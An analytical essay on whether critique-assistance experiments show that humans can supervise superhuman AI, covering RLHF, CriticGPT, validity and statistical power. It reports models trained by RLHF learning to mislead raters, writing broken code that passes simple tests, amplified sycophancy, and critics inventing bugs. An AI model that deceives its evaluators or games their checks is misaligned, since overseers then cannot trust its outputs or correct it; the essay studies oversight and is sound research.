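# What critique-assistance experiments can show about supervising superhuman AI

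## Critique assistance and the question of external validity

Critique assistance is a way of supervising AI systems in which a model, called the critic, writes short statements of what is wrong with an output, and a person, called the rater, reads these critiques while judging the output. The model that wrote the output is called the author model. Researchers test the method by having raters judge outputs with and without critiques. Raters have caught more flaws with critiques, and developers have offered this as a reason to hope that people could supervise superhuman systems, meaning systems that outperform human experts at the tasks being supervised.

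External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks, systems and settings other than the ones in the study. Nearly all the value of critique-assistance experiments depends on it, because they are run to learn about supervising superhuman AI. The experiments so far used small pools of raters and short tasks, and the models that wrote the outputs were much weaker than those of late 2026.

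### How raters' mistakes get into a model

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks. It gives each response y a score r(y). In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure relies on the raters' picks and never checks them against the truth, so the scores reproduce any mistakes the raters make consistently.

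Training can also make the error bigger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In its idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. A bad habit becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with that factor. In an invented example, a model gives a flattering wrong answer half the time and a correct one otherwise, and raters prefer the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time. The odds of a flattering answer after training are then 1.5 to the power β. The model flatters 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, matching the raters' rate of preference for flattery, and 88 per cent of the time at β = 5.

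The reward model cannot filter out such errors, because a preference label records which response won but not why. Written rules do not reliably help either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model rated responses under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the reward model fitted to its preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the result on real people. They trained two small models of 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, the other to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more outputs, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that raters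 accepted rose by 18.3 points. The programming half is somewhat contrived, because the researchers had noticed that raters check a program with two or three simple tests, and they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. Unsurprisingly, it learned to write broken programs that pass simple tests. The question-answering half is harder to dismiss. One of its reward models was trained on ordinary public votes on chatbot responses, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

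### Scalable oversight and recursive reward modelling

If raters miss flaws, one remedy is to help them find more. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to the task at hand. The paper also explains that the problem is awkward to study because researchers want methods that work on systems broadly better than people, and had no such systems at the time of writing. Researchers therefore use stand-in setups such as sandwiching, where the model outperforms the raters at a task that experts can still check.

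Critiques come from an older proposal, recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People first train an agent A₁ with ordinary feedback on a task they can judge unaided. At each later step k, the previous agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps them judge the work of the new agent Aₖ. One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. A person has to read a whole novel to score it properly, which makes feedback slow and expensive. An assistant could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, so people can train the assistant by ordinary means and then use it to score the novels.

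Leike and colleagues state openly that the scheme assumes judging an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks. This is true of some mathematical problems. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. Judging a yes-or-no answer given without an explanation is about as hard as producing it, though Leike and colleagues think the advantage returns once the user also asks for an explanation. They leave other matters open. The user has to break the evaluation into parts that cover everything, because the next agent may do anything at all with a neglected part. Nobody knew whether small mistakes in one assistant would grow into larger ones in the agent it helps to train, or whether a good design could reduce them.

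*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats the critique as a simple form of such help. Applied one level down, the assumption is that checking a critique should be easier than judging the output without one, much as confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. People can then train the critic by rating its critiques, and use the critic when they rate the author model. A critique experiment tests only one step of this process, so it provides no evidence about errors that build up over several.

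### The basic experiment

In a critique-assistance experiment, researchers collect a set of outputs and establish a ground truth for each, an independent standard for scoring raters' judgements. They randomly assign raters to judge the outputs with or without critiques. Both conditions cover the same outputs, but no rater should judge the same output twice, since the first look would help with the second. The usual score is the detection rate, the share of flawed outputs whose flaw the rater finds. The assistance effect is the assisted raters' score minus the unassisted raters' score on the same kind of item.

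If unassisted raters find the flaw in 40 of 100 flawed outputs and assisted raters find it in 55, the assistance effect is 15 percentage points, or a relative improvement of more than a third. Readers comparing studies need to know which figure each study reports. Saunders and colleagues ran this type of comparison on summaries, and OpenAI researchers ran one on code in 2024.

### Internal, construct and external validity

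"Critiques improve supervision" is a causal generalisation. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) write such claims as "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions. A claim of this form can be wrong about the cause, the effect, the conditions, or whether the relationship is causal. In their imaginary example, a court posts reminders to jurors. Jurors whose postcard threatens fines or imprisonment turn up more often than those who receive a plain reminder, and the court's researchers conclude that threats work.

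Internal validity is the extent to which an experiment shows that the critiques caused the difference between the two groups, rather than the assisted raters being more careful or getting easier items. Random assignment largely addresses this problem, but chance differences between the groups can still matter a good deal when there are few raters.

Construct validity concerns whether the cause and the effect are labeled correctly. The threatening postcard, for example, may have worked because its text was longer. Similarly, a rater who sees a list of critiques may find more flaws only because the list slows him down and makes him look again. If so, raters given a list of empty remarks would also find some of those extra flaws, and a control group would show whether they do.

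The bigger worry is whether finding more flaws amounts to better supervision. Good supervision means accepting good outputs as well as rejecting bad ones, and a rater who calls every output flawed can reach a detection rate of 100 per cent. Even a fair measure of flaw-finding doesn't directly measure how well raters compare responses, which is the judgement RLHF relies on. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. They chose finding critiques partly because they expected it to be the task where an effect was easiest to measure.

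External validity concerns γ. In the imaginary court's second trial, in a richer county next door, the same postcard has no effect. The standard reference is the textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, which describes every experiment by its units (usually people), treatments, outcomes and settings, and asks whether the causal relationship holds when these vary. They observe that most experiments are highly local, with a convenient sample of people, one version of the treatment, often a single setting, and one point in time. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) states that no design, randomised or observational, can guarantee external validity, and attributes most of the problem to treatments whose effects vary between units.

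An effect found in one setting may also appear in another but differ in size. *Validity*, a chapter of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes a study of about 300 Californian homes in which telling people how their electricity use compared with their neighbours' led them to use less. Later experiments covered about 8.5 million households at 111 sites. The comparisons still reduced consumption, but by less at the sites that joined later, perhaps because the utilities with the most environmentally minded customers had signed up first. For many policies this would be a good result, and Shadish and colleagues hold that the conditions that matter most are usually those that reverse an effect, rather than those that shrink it. I think a smaller effect is a more serious problem for supervision, as for any safety measure, because a small improvement can leave most flaws in place.

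### The assistance effect as a function

In a critique experiment the rater is the unit and the critic supplies the treatment. The task and the author model make up most of the setting. With the outcome measure held fixed, the assistance effect E depends on these four things:

E(rater, task, author model, critic) = D₁(rater, task, author model, critic) − D₀(rater, task, author model)

The assistance effect, E, is D₁ − D₀, where D₁ is the detection rate with critiques and D₀ the rate without. The critic affects only D₁, so the two rates can change by different amounts, and E alone can mislead. Suppose a stronger author model hides its flaws better, and the detection rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent without critiques and from 75 to 35 per cent with them. E rises from 15 to 25 percentage points, which looks like progress, but assisted raters now miss 65 per cent of flaws instead of 25 per cent.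 Judging whether supervision would work therefore requires D₁ as well as E.

A study with one pool of raters, one task, one author model and one critic measures this function at one point. More raters and more items make that estimate more precise but give no information about the slope in any direction. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, show formally that if the effect depends linearly on the features of a site, an experiment at S sites supplies at most S − 1 independent comparisons. A single critique study therefore supplies none. Their application uses microcredit trials in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh, with nine terms describing the lending environment. Six countries give five comparisons, so at least four combinations of those terms would stay undetermined even with unlimited borrowers in every country.

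A second study that changes both the author model and the critic cannot, on its own, separate their effects. Suppose the first study pairs a weak author model with a weak critic and finds an effect of 10 points, and the second pairs a stronger author model with a stronger critic and finds 15. If the effect is linear, the two changes together add 5 points. Perhaps the stronger author model reduces the effect by 5 points and the stronger critic increases it by 10, or perhaps the figures are 20 and 25. Both readings fit the data, but if the stronger author model faced the weak critic, critiques would help by 5 points on the first reading and do harm by 10 points on the second. Assuming that neither change can shift the effect by more than 10 points in either direction narrows the answer to between 5 and 20, but that assumption needs defending. For another equal step up in both models, each reading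 predicts an effect of 20 points. That agreement depends entirely on the effect being linear, which two data points cannot test, and Boyarsky and colleagues say that their method does not assess departures from the model it assumes.

The superhuman case is outside the range sampled in the experiments on three of the four variables. The task is harder, and the author model and the critic are both stronger, while the rater is still a person. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) distinguishes between generalising a result to the population the sample came from and transporting it to a different population. Applying these results to superhuman AI is transporting them to a very different population.

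By December 2026, models could do much more than those in the 2022 critique experiments, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, dozens of Anthropic's agents, working under one researcher, completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Models' abilities remain uneven, however. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task from its own work. The 2022 models whose work was critiqued wrote summaries of up to a paragraph. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) put the time needed to judge a summary at about ten minutes, and acknowledged that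 the task was not difficult for people and that the models were not more capable than people.

Shadish and colleagues consider extrapolating beyond a sampled range much harder than interpolating within it, though they do not rule it out. Extrapolation works better when researchers know why an effect occurs. The proposed explanation for critique assistance is that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find one. Experiments can test this directly by measuring how often raters accept true critiques and reject false ones as the outputs get harder to judge.

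## The two main experiments and what they measured

Most of the evidence that critiques help raters comes from two OpenAI studies, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Both used contractors who were already producing training data for OpenAI's models, and in both, raters with critiques noticed more flaws. Developers also want to train better models on the judgements of assisted raters, but neither study did this.

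### Summaries with eight critiques

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to find flaws in short summaries that each answered a question about a text, such as what a story's setting was. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. For the experiment, they chose longer passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 English words, to see a larger effect from the critiques.

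The same model served as author and critic. It learned both jobs by imitating summaries and critiques written by contractors. The researchers used no reinforcement learning, so they thought the critic was unlikely to raise an objection that no contractor would have written. In effect, it raised the kinds of objections the raters' own colleagues would raise, but more persistently.

Each question came with three summaries. The author model wrote one, and a contractor wrote another in good faith. The same contractor then wrote a third containing a planted flaw, a deliberate error meant to be hard to spot. Raters saw each summary either with or without critiques, which made six conditions. Six raters, none of whom had seen the text before, took one condition each.

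Assisted raters saw eight critiques, minus any duplicates, ranked by how helpful the model predicted each would be. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they used. All raters were told to list as many flaws as they could think of, reading only as much of the text as they needed. They had no time limit. They also rated each summary from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect.

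Raters found at least one flaw in the author model's summaries 54 per cent of the time without critiques and 78 per cent of the time with them. With critiques, the mean rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9, and raters listed about 50 per cent more flaws in about the same time. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, but raters also reported more major and critical ones.

Nobody knows how many of those summaries were flawed, so the rise from 54 to 78 per cent doesn't measure a change in the detection rate. The planted flaws give a firmer figure, because the contractor who wrote each misleading summary also recorded its flaw and later checked whether the raters had found it. Unassisted raters found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time and assisted raters 45 per cent, with error bars of about five points on each figure. Assistance therefore raised detection by 18 points, though assisted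 raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The contractors also judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid. They accepted 73 per cent of critiques from unassisted raters and 71 per cent from assisted raters, which suggests that raters were not simply copying bad critiques. But assisted raters wrote more critiques. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which, given the acceptance rates, implies that the number of invalid ones rose by roughly 70 per cent, from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

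### One item: what happened to Yafa

A randomly chosen item illustrates what these figures measure. The question was what happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take her father, but in the misleading one it was her mother. The author model wrote that Yafa was afraid the soldiers would take her candy, and did not mention her father.

The unassisted rater of the misleading summary spotted the error, called it major and gave the summary 5 out of 7. The assisted rater, using a critique that pointed out the same error, called it critical but gave the summary 7 out of 7. That score was probably a slip, and both raters did detect the error.

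Both raters complained that the honest summary should have mentioned Yafa running upstairs to look for her father's gloves. The unassisted rater called this omission minor and gave the summary a 6, while the assisted rater called it medium and gave it a 5. The unassisted rater therefore scored the honest summary above the false one, 6 to 5. The assisted rater scored the false one higher, 7 to 5, so a developer who trained on the assisted scores would be rewarding the false summary.

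The assisted rater gave the author model's summary a 1, as it deserved, while the unassisted rater gave it a 3. The only critique the assisted rater used said that the answer was incorrect, and the rater supplied the explanation. One item can't establish the averages, but this one shows that a rater can find a flaw and still give the wrong score, which a detection rate would not capture.

### Code review with CriticGPT

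Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on a harder and more practical task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written in answer to users' requests. They used RLHF to train their critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and recorded them. The contractors had access to a critic and were told to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings.

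In one published example, ChatGPT wrote a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly objected that someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir-old". On a longer version of the same program, CriticGPT also complained that the code opened files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the other problems there.

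The raters reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals. Assisted raters started with a form prefilled with the critic's comments, which they could keep, reword or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

The study used a set of planted bugs and a set of natural flaws, meaning errors that the author model had made by itself. People chose the planted bugs, so these may not resemble a model's own mistakes. The set of natural flaws included only those that an earlier rater had already caught, so it leaves out the bugs that raters most need help finding. The natural flaws were also easier to find and less severe on average.

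Other contractors rated the reviews by comparing four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors working alone. On code with planted bugs, the raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. On natural flaws, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

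The only figure that involves an assisted rater is smaller than these. On natural flaws, contractors preferred an assisted person's review to an unassisted person's 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described this as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it 60 per cent of the time. That wording overstates the result, because the contractors were choosing the better of two written reviews, and nobody recorded whether either reviewer would have reached the right verdict on the code. Contractors also often disagreed with each other about which critique was better overall, although they agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug.

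McAleese and colleagues also asked whether each review was comprehensive, meaning that it included every clear and severe problem. Assisted raters wrote more comprehensive reviews than unassisted raters, but no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone. Assisted raters made fewer false claims and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unassisted raters. So CriticGPT found most of the problems, and the raters mainly removed bad comments. If that division of labour is typical, an assisted rater will seldom catch a flaw that the critic missed.

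### Second looks at "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked someone to review the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6 per cent of the time.

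The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so we can't conclude from them that critiques made the second raters four times as good at finding overlooked flaws. The 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6 per cent covers "flawless" answers whether or not a critic would have objected to them.

Suppose any second rater would mark down the same 6 of 100 "flawless" answers, and the critic flags 25 of the 100, including those 6. Second raters who received only the flagged answers would mark down 6 of 25, or 24 per cent, without reading any critiques. The whole increase from 6 to 24 per cent here comes from choosing which answers to recheck. In the real experiment the critiques probably did help, but the comparison cannot show how much unless unassisted raters also review the same flagged answers. A developer could still use the critic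 to decide which answers to recheck.

### From more flaws to a better model

The case for critiques is that they help raters list more flaws, that listing more flaws leads raters to give more accurate labels (the ratings or preferences used in training), and that more accurate labels produce a better model. Each of the first two outcomes serves as a proxy for the next, which would be harder to measure.

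| Step | Summaries (2022) | Code (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters list more flaws | Yes: about 50 per cent more, and planted flaws found 45 instead of 27 per cent of the time | Yes: more comprehensive reviews than unassisted raters |
| Labels are more accurate | Ratings fell, with no independent standard for the correct rating | No significant help in a side experiment on competition problems |
| The trained model is better | No test | No test |

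On the last row, McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would compare models trained with and without critique assistance for the raters. Because this is expensive, they assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They note that this assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

The second step is less secure than it looks, even in the summary study. It would be natural to take the fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 as a sign that assisted raters were judging more accurately. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and if critiques take 0.7 off every response, that difference stays the same:

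(r(y) − 0.7) − (r(y′) − 0.7) = r(y) − r(y′)

Critiques that made raters equally harsh about every response would have no effect on training. Useful critiques must lower the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones, and a fall in the average score for one kind of summary can't show whether they do. In the comparison task that Saunders and colleagues abandoned, model-written critiques brought improvements too small to distinguish from noise.

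McAleese and colleagues' side experiment tested label accuracy directly. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-competition problems, where one solution passed the official tests and the other failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had to generate a great many solutions to get a correct one, while the critic used far less computation on each critique. They also used an early critic that lacked the search method they added later. A stronger critic might well have helped. Still, the result matters because this was the only test in either study that scored raters' verdicts on whole outputs against an objective standard.

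*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on this step. The researchers gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics and English, chosen because AI models answered them better than the graduates did. In one condition the graduates saw two AI answers with the reasoning behind them. In another they also saw two AI critiques of those answers. The researchers repeated this with a smaller and a larger model.

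| Subject and model | Correct with AI answers only | Correct with answers and critiques | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | +3.1 points |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | +1.6 points |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | +7.8 points |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% | −3.1 points |

The percentages are consistent with 64 answers per condition, in which case the largest gain was five extra correct answers and the smallest was one. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The paper draws a more hopeful conclusion because it compares the raters with the AI outputs they were judging, and the raters usually did better. That is encouraging for supervision in general, but these results only weakly support the claim that critiques make raters' verdicts more accurate.

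### Nitpicks, false claims and longer lists

More flaws may not mean better labels, partly because a longer list tends to include both more real bugs and more bad claims. Suppose each claim in a critique independently has a 10 per cent chance of identifying the serious bug in a program. A critique with one claim finds the bug 10 per cent of the time, while a critique with eight finds it 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, of the time, even though each claim is no more likely to identify it. If half of all claims are trivial or false, the longer critique also contains four bad claims on average.

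In both studies, more criticism went with more flaws being caught or reported. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. In an early trial for the summary study, raters listed 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 when they saw four and 1.31 when they saw eight. The number of flaws raters report evidently depends partly on how many critiques researchers show them.

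Summaries are especially easy to nitpick because every summary leaves something out. In one of Saunders and colleagues' samples, the question was about Noël Oakeshott's family. The model's summary named her parents and husband and mentioned that she had four children. In four of its eight critiques, the critic pointed out that the children's names were missing, and a human judge marked all four as helpful. The judge may have been right to, but a rater who accepts such complaints will find a flaw in almost any summary, so finding one no longer separates good summaries from bad ones.

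Studies of ordinary code review, in which programmers check changes to software before adopting them, support the same conclusion. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted problems. Those who started from a review by ChatGPT found more low-severity problems than those working by hand, but no more high-severity ones. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the ChatGPT reviews also did not save the developers time or make them more confident. The developers used a general-purpose model instead of a specially trained critic, which may partly explain why the result is worse than OpenAI's.

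*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many improvements, but spotted only 10 per cent of the problems that people had raised. About 40 per cent of its additional comments were meaningful, but someone has to read the others too.

McAleese and colleagues turned this trade-off into a setting they could adjust. Their search method generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

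reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

where λ is a number the developer chooses. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which find more real problems and make more false claims. The researchers don't know which setting would help raters most, because finding out would mean collecting a separate set of training data for each one.

### When a false critique looks like a true one

False critiques are a more serious problem than nitpicks, which at least tend to be true. A misleading critique of a good output can look exactly like a valid critique of a bad one. The rater can tell them apart only by checking them against the text or the code, which is hard in the situations critiques are meant for.

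McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's review of a short encryption program. CriticGPT warned that the way the program loaded its encryption library could cause a clash with an older, insecure library, and that the program discarded a tag needed to confirm that nobody had altered the message. The researchers note that at least one of the comments on this program describes a bug that doesn't exist, but they don't say which. Both warnings sound equally expert to a reader without a background in cryptography, and a rater faces the same difficulty in judging them.

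A critic that also objects convincingly to good outputs can raise the detection rate while making raters' verdicts less accurate. A rater who cannot check any of 100 outputs, 30 of which are flawed, might approve them all. He would be right about 70 and detect no flaws. If a critic then raised convincing objections to all 30 flawed outputs and 35 of the 70 good ones, and he believed every objection, his detection rate would rise from zero to 100 per cent, but he would be right about only 65 outputs.

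Saunders and colleagues saw this problem and used the planted flaws to address it. Whoever plants a flaw knows it is real, so raters who report it can't have been fooled by a false critique. The validity of the other critiques on a rater's list still depended on the contractor's judgement. Planted flaws also can't be used to measure how often raters reject good output, because that requires outputs that someone has independently verified as correct.

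When researchers do include correct outputs, reviewers can wrongly reject many of them. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs, without human raters. According to its subtitle, the models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends that teams measure false rejections explicitly and verify a reviewer's explanations, particularly if the reviewer rejects a lot. It also found that testing with artificial bugs had hidden some of the reviewers' misses, which is a reason not to rely on planted flaws alone.

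### Work with raters and reviewers since 2024

Since CriticGPT, researchers have tested several other kinds of help for raters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people judged a model's answers knowing that the model was usually, but not always, correct. The help was either a pair of arguments, one for each possible answer, or guidance on researching the model's claims online. Neither helped overall, though the paired arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a larger fact-checking experiment with one unassisted group and nine given different forms of AI help, each with about 80 active raters. This design can compare one form of help with another, which Saunders and colleagues had left for future work.

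In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into the process by which its raters label training data. It also acknowledged that raters sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about bugs the critic had invented. Eighteen months later, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and had not been suitable for practical deployment. They described a new reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs, and that comments on code for working programmers.

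For this reviewer OpenAI deliberately accepted missing somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people ignore a tool that bothers them too often. A comment is worth making, on their account, when

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm. If a real bug would cost an hour, a check takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15, the reviewer should speak up only when p is above about 27 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance during training. There, automated checks should catch as many errors as possible, and it matters much less if they are oversensitive, because no person has to read what they produce.

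By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments, and the figure was 46 per cent for code written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent. This evidence comes from real work on a much larger scale than either experiment, and it suggests that people find many of the comments worth acting on. But a programmer may change code that was already correct, and no comparison group worked without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also do not report a comparison between models trained on assisted and unassisted human labels, so the third step in the case for critiques remains an assumption.

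## Small rater pools and statistical power

The gains in OpenAI's two experiments are averages over particular contractors judging particular outputs, and other contractors or outputs would have given somewhat different averages. The size of the difference depends heavily on the number of contractors. The number of judgements is a poor guide to it, because a few people can make many judgements.

### Power and the smallest detectable effect

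Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually count an effect as detected, or statistically significant, when a difference at least that large would arise by chance alone less than 5 per cent of the time. The usual target for power is 80 per cent. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) describes this target as a compromise between certainty and the cost of more data. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

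*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65 per cent of all people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80 per cent of the time, but a survey of 25 people would detect it only about 30 per cent of the time. Only a large difference can reach significance in a sample of 25, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true preference, and occasionally they show the opposite preference.

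Brysbaert and Stevens showed that a reasonably large experiment can easily miss a real effect. They used data from 1,020 people who had to decide whether strings of letters were words. People answered about 16 milliseconds faster when closely related letters had flashed up first, and with so much data the effect is beyond doubt. When the researchers drew random subsets of 40 people and 40 words, an experiment of that size had, on average, a 41 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

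Studies of language models are often small. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons in which people rated texts from a new model and an older one, from 41 papers at a major conference in 2019. In 69 per cent of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design used three raters. They found by simulation that three raters and 100 items are too few to reliably detect a difference under typical conditions unless the true difference is at least a fifth of the rating scale. In 28 per cent of the experiments, the researchers did not report how many raters took part.

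Adequate statistical power is harder to achieve as models improve. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, notes that texts from high-quality models may differ less often or more subtly, so detecting the differences takes more human judgements. Natural flaws also become rarer, so researchers need more outputs to find them. To obtain 100 flawed outputs, they need about 330 outputs if the author model makes an error in 30 per cent of them, and 2,000 if the rate falls to 5 per cent.

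### Why 1,000 ratings can count as 169

Some raters are more careful or know more than others. If a rater has judged 49 outputs well, he will probably judge the fiftieth well too, so we learn less about raters in general from his fiftieth judgement than from a first judgement by someone new. Statisticians measure this with the within-rater correlation ρ, the correlation between two ratings by the same person. At ρ = 0 the ratings are independent, and at ρ = 1 every further rating by the same person is redundant.

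The cost follows from a short calculation. Let s² be the variance of a single rating. A rater's average over n items combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs²:

variance of one rater's average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·ρs²] / n² = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Averaging over R raters divides this by R. An average of N fully independent ratings has variance s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative:

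effective ratings = R·n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Consider a study with two groups, or arms, one with critiques and one without. Each arm has 20 raters who judge 50 items each, about 70 per cent of the judgements are correct, and ρ is 0.1. The 1,000 ratings in each arm are worth 1,000 / 5.9, or about 169 independent ones. The minimum detectable effect for a difference between two proportions near p is approximately

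(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / effective ratings)

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power target. With p = 0.7 and 169 effective ratings, it is about 14 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 1,000 ratings as independent would put it at about 6.

| Raters per arm | Items each | Ratings per arm | Effective ratings | Smallest detectable effect |
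|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 17.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | 13.0 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 294 | 10.6 points |
| 155 | 50 | 7,750 | 1,314 | 5.0 points |

Giving each rater ten times as many items improves the result by less than a point, because the effective number of ratings cannot exceed R/ρ, which is 200 here. Spreading the same 1,000 ratings over twice as many people helps more. The study would need about 155 raters in each arm to detect a 5-point effect.

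The smallest detectable effect depends on ρ, and Card and colleagues note that papers rarely report how much raters vary. A ρ of 0.1 implies that the raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so roughly two-thirds lie between 55 and 85 per cent. A pool of trained contractors may well be more uniform. The smallest detectable effect is about 11 points at ρ = 0.05 and about 19 at ρ = 0.2.

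Ignoring ρ can also produce false positives. In the example, an analyst who treats the ratings as independent underestimates the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the result) by a factor of 2.4. If critiques made no difference, this analyst would still find a significant effect about 42 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

### Items are a sample too

Researchers want to know whether critiques help with outputs of a certain kind, and the 50 outputs in an experiment are only a sample. Psychologists have discussed this problem since at least a 1973 paper by Clark. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the example of a memory researcher who tests people on a list of words and wants her conclusions to hold for other people and other words. If she only compares people's average scores over the whole list,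 she treats the words as if no others existed. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports substantial biases when analysts ignore variation among either people or stimuli.

The effect of critiques is likely to vary a lot between outputs, because a critic either mentions the flaw in an output or doesn't. Suppose it names the flaw in half of all flawed outputs, raising the detection rate by 40 points for those outputs and having no effect on the rest. The average effect is 20 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points across outputs. With 50 outputs, the random choice of outputs alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5.5 points on either side of the average. With 10 outputs, the margin is more than 12 points. Hiring more raters doesn't narrow these intervals, since the new raters judge the same outputs.

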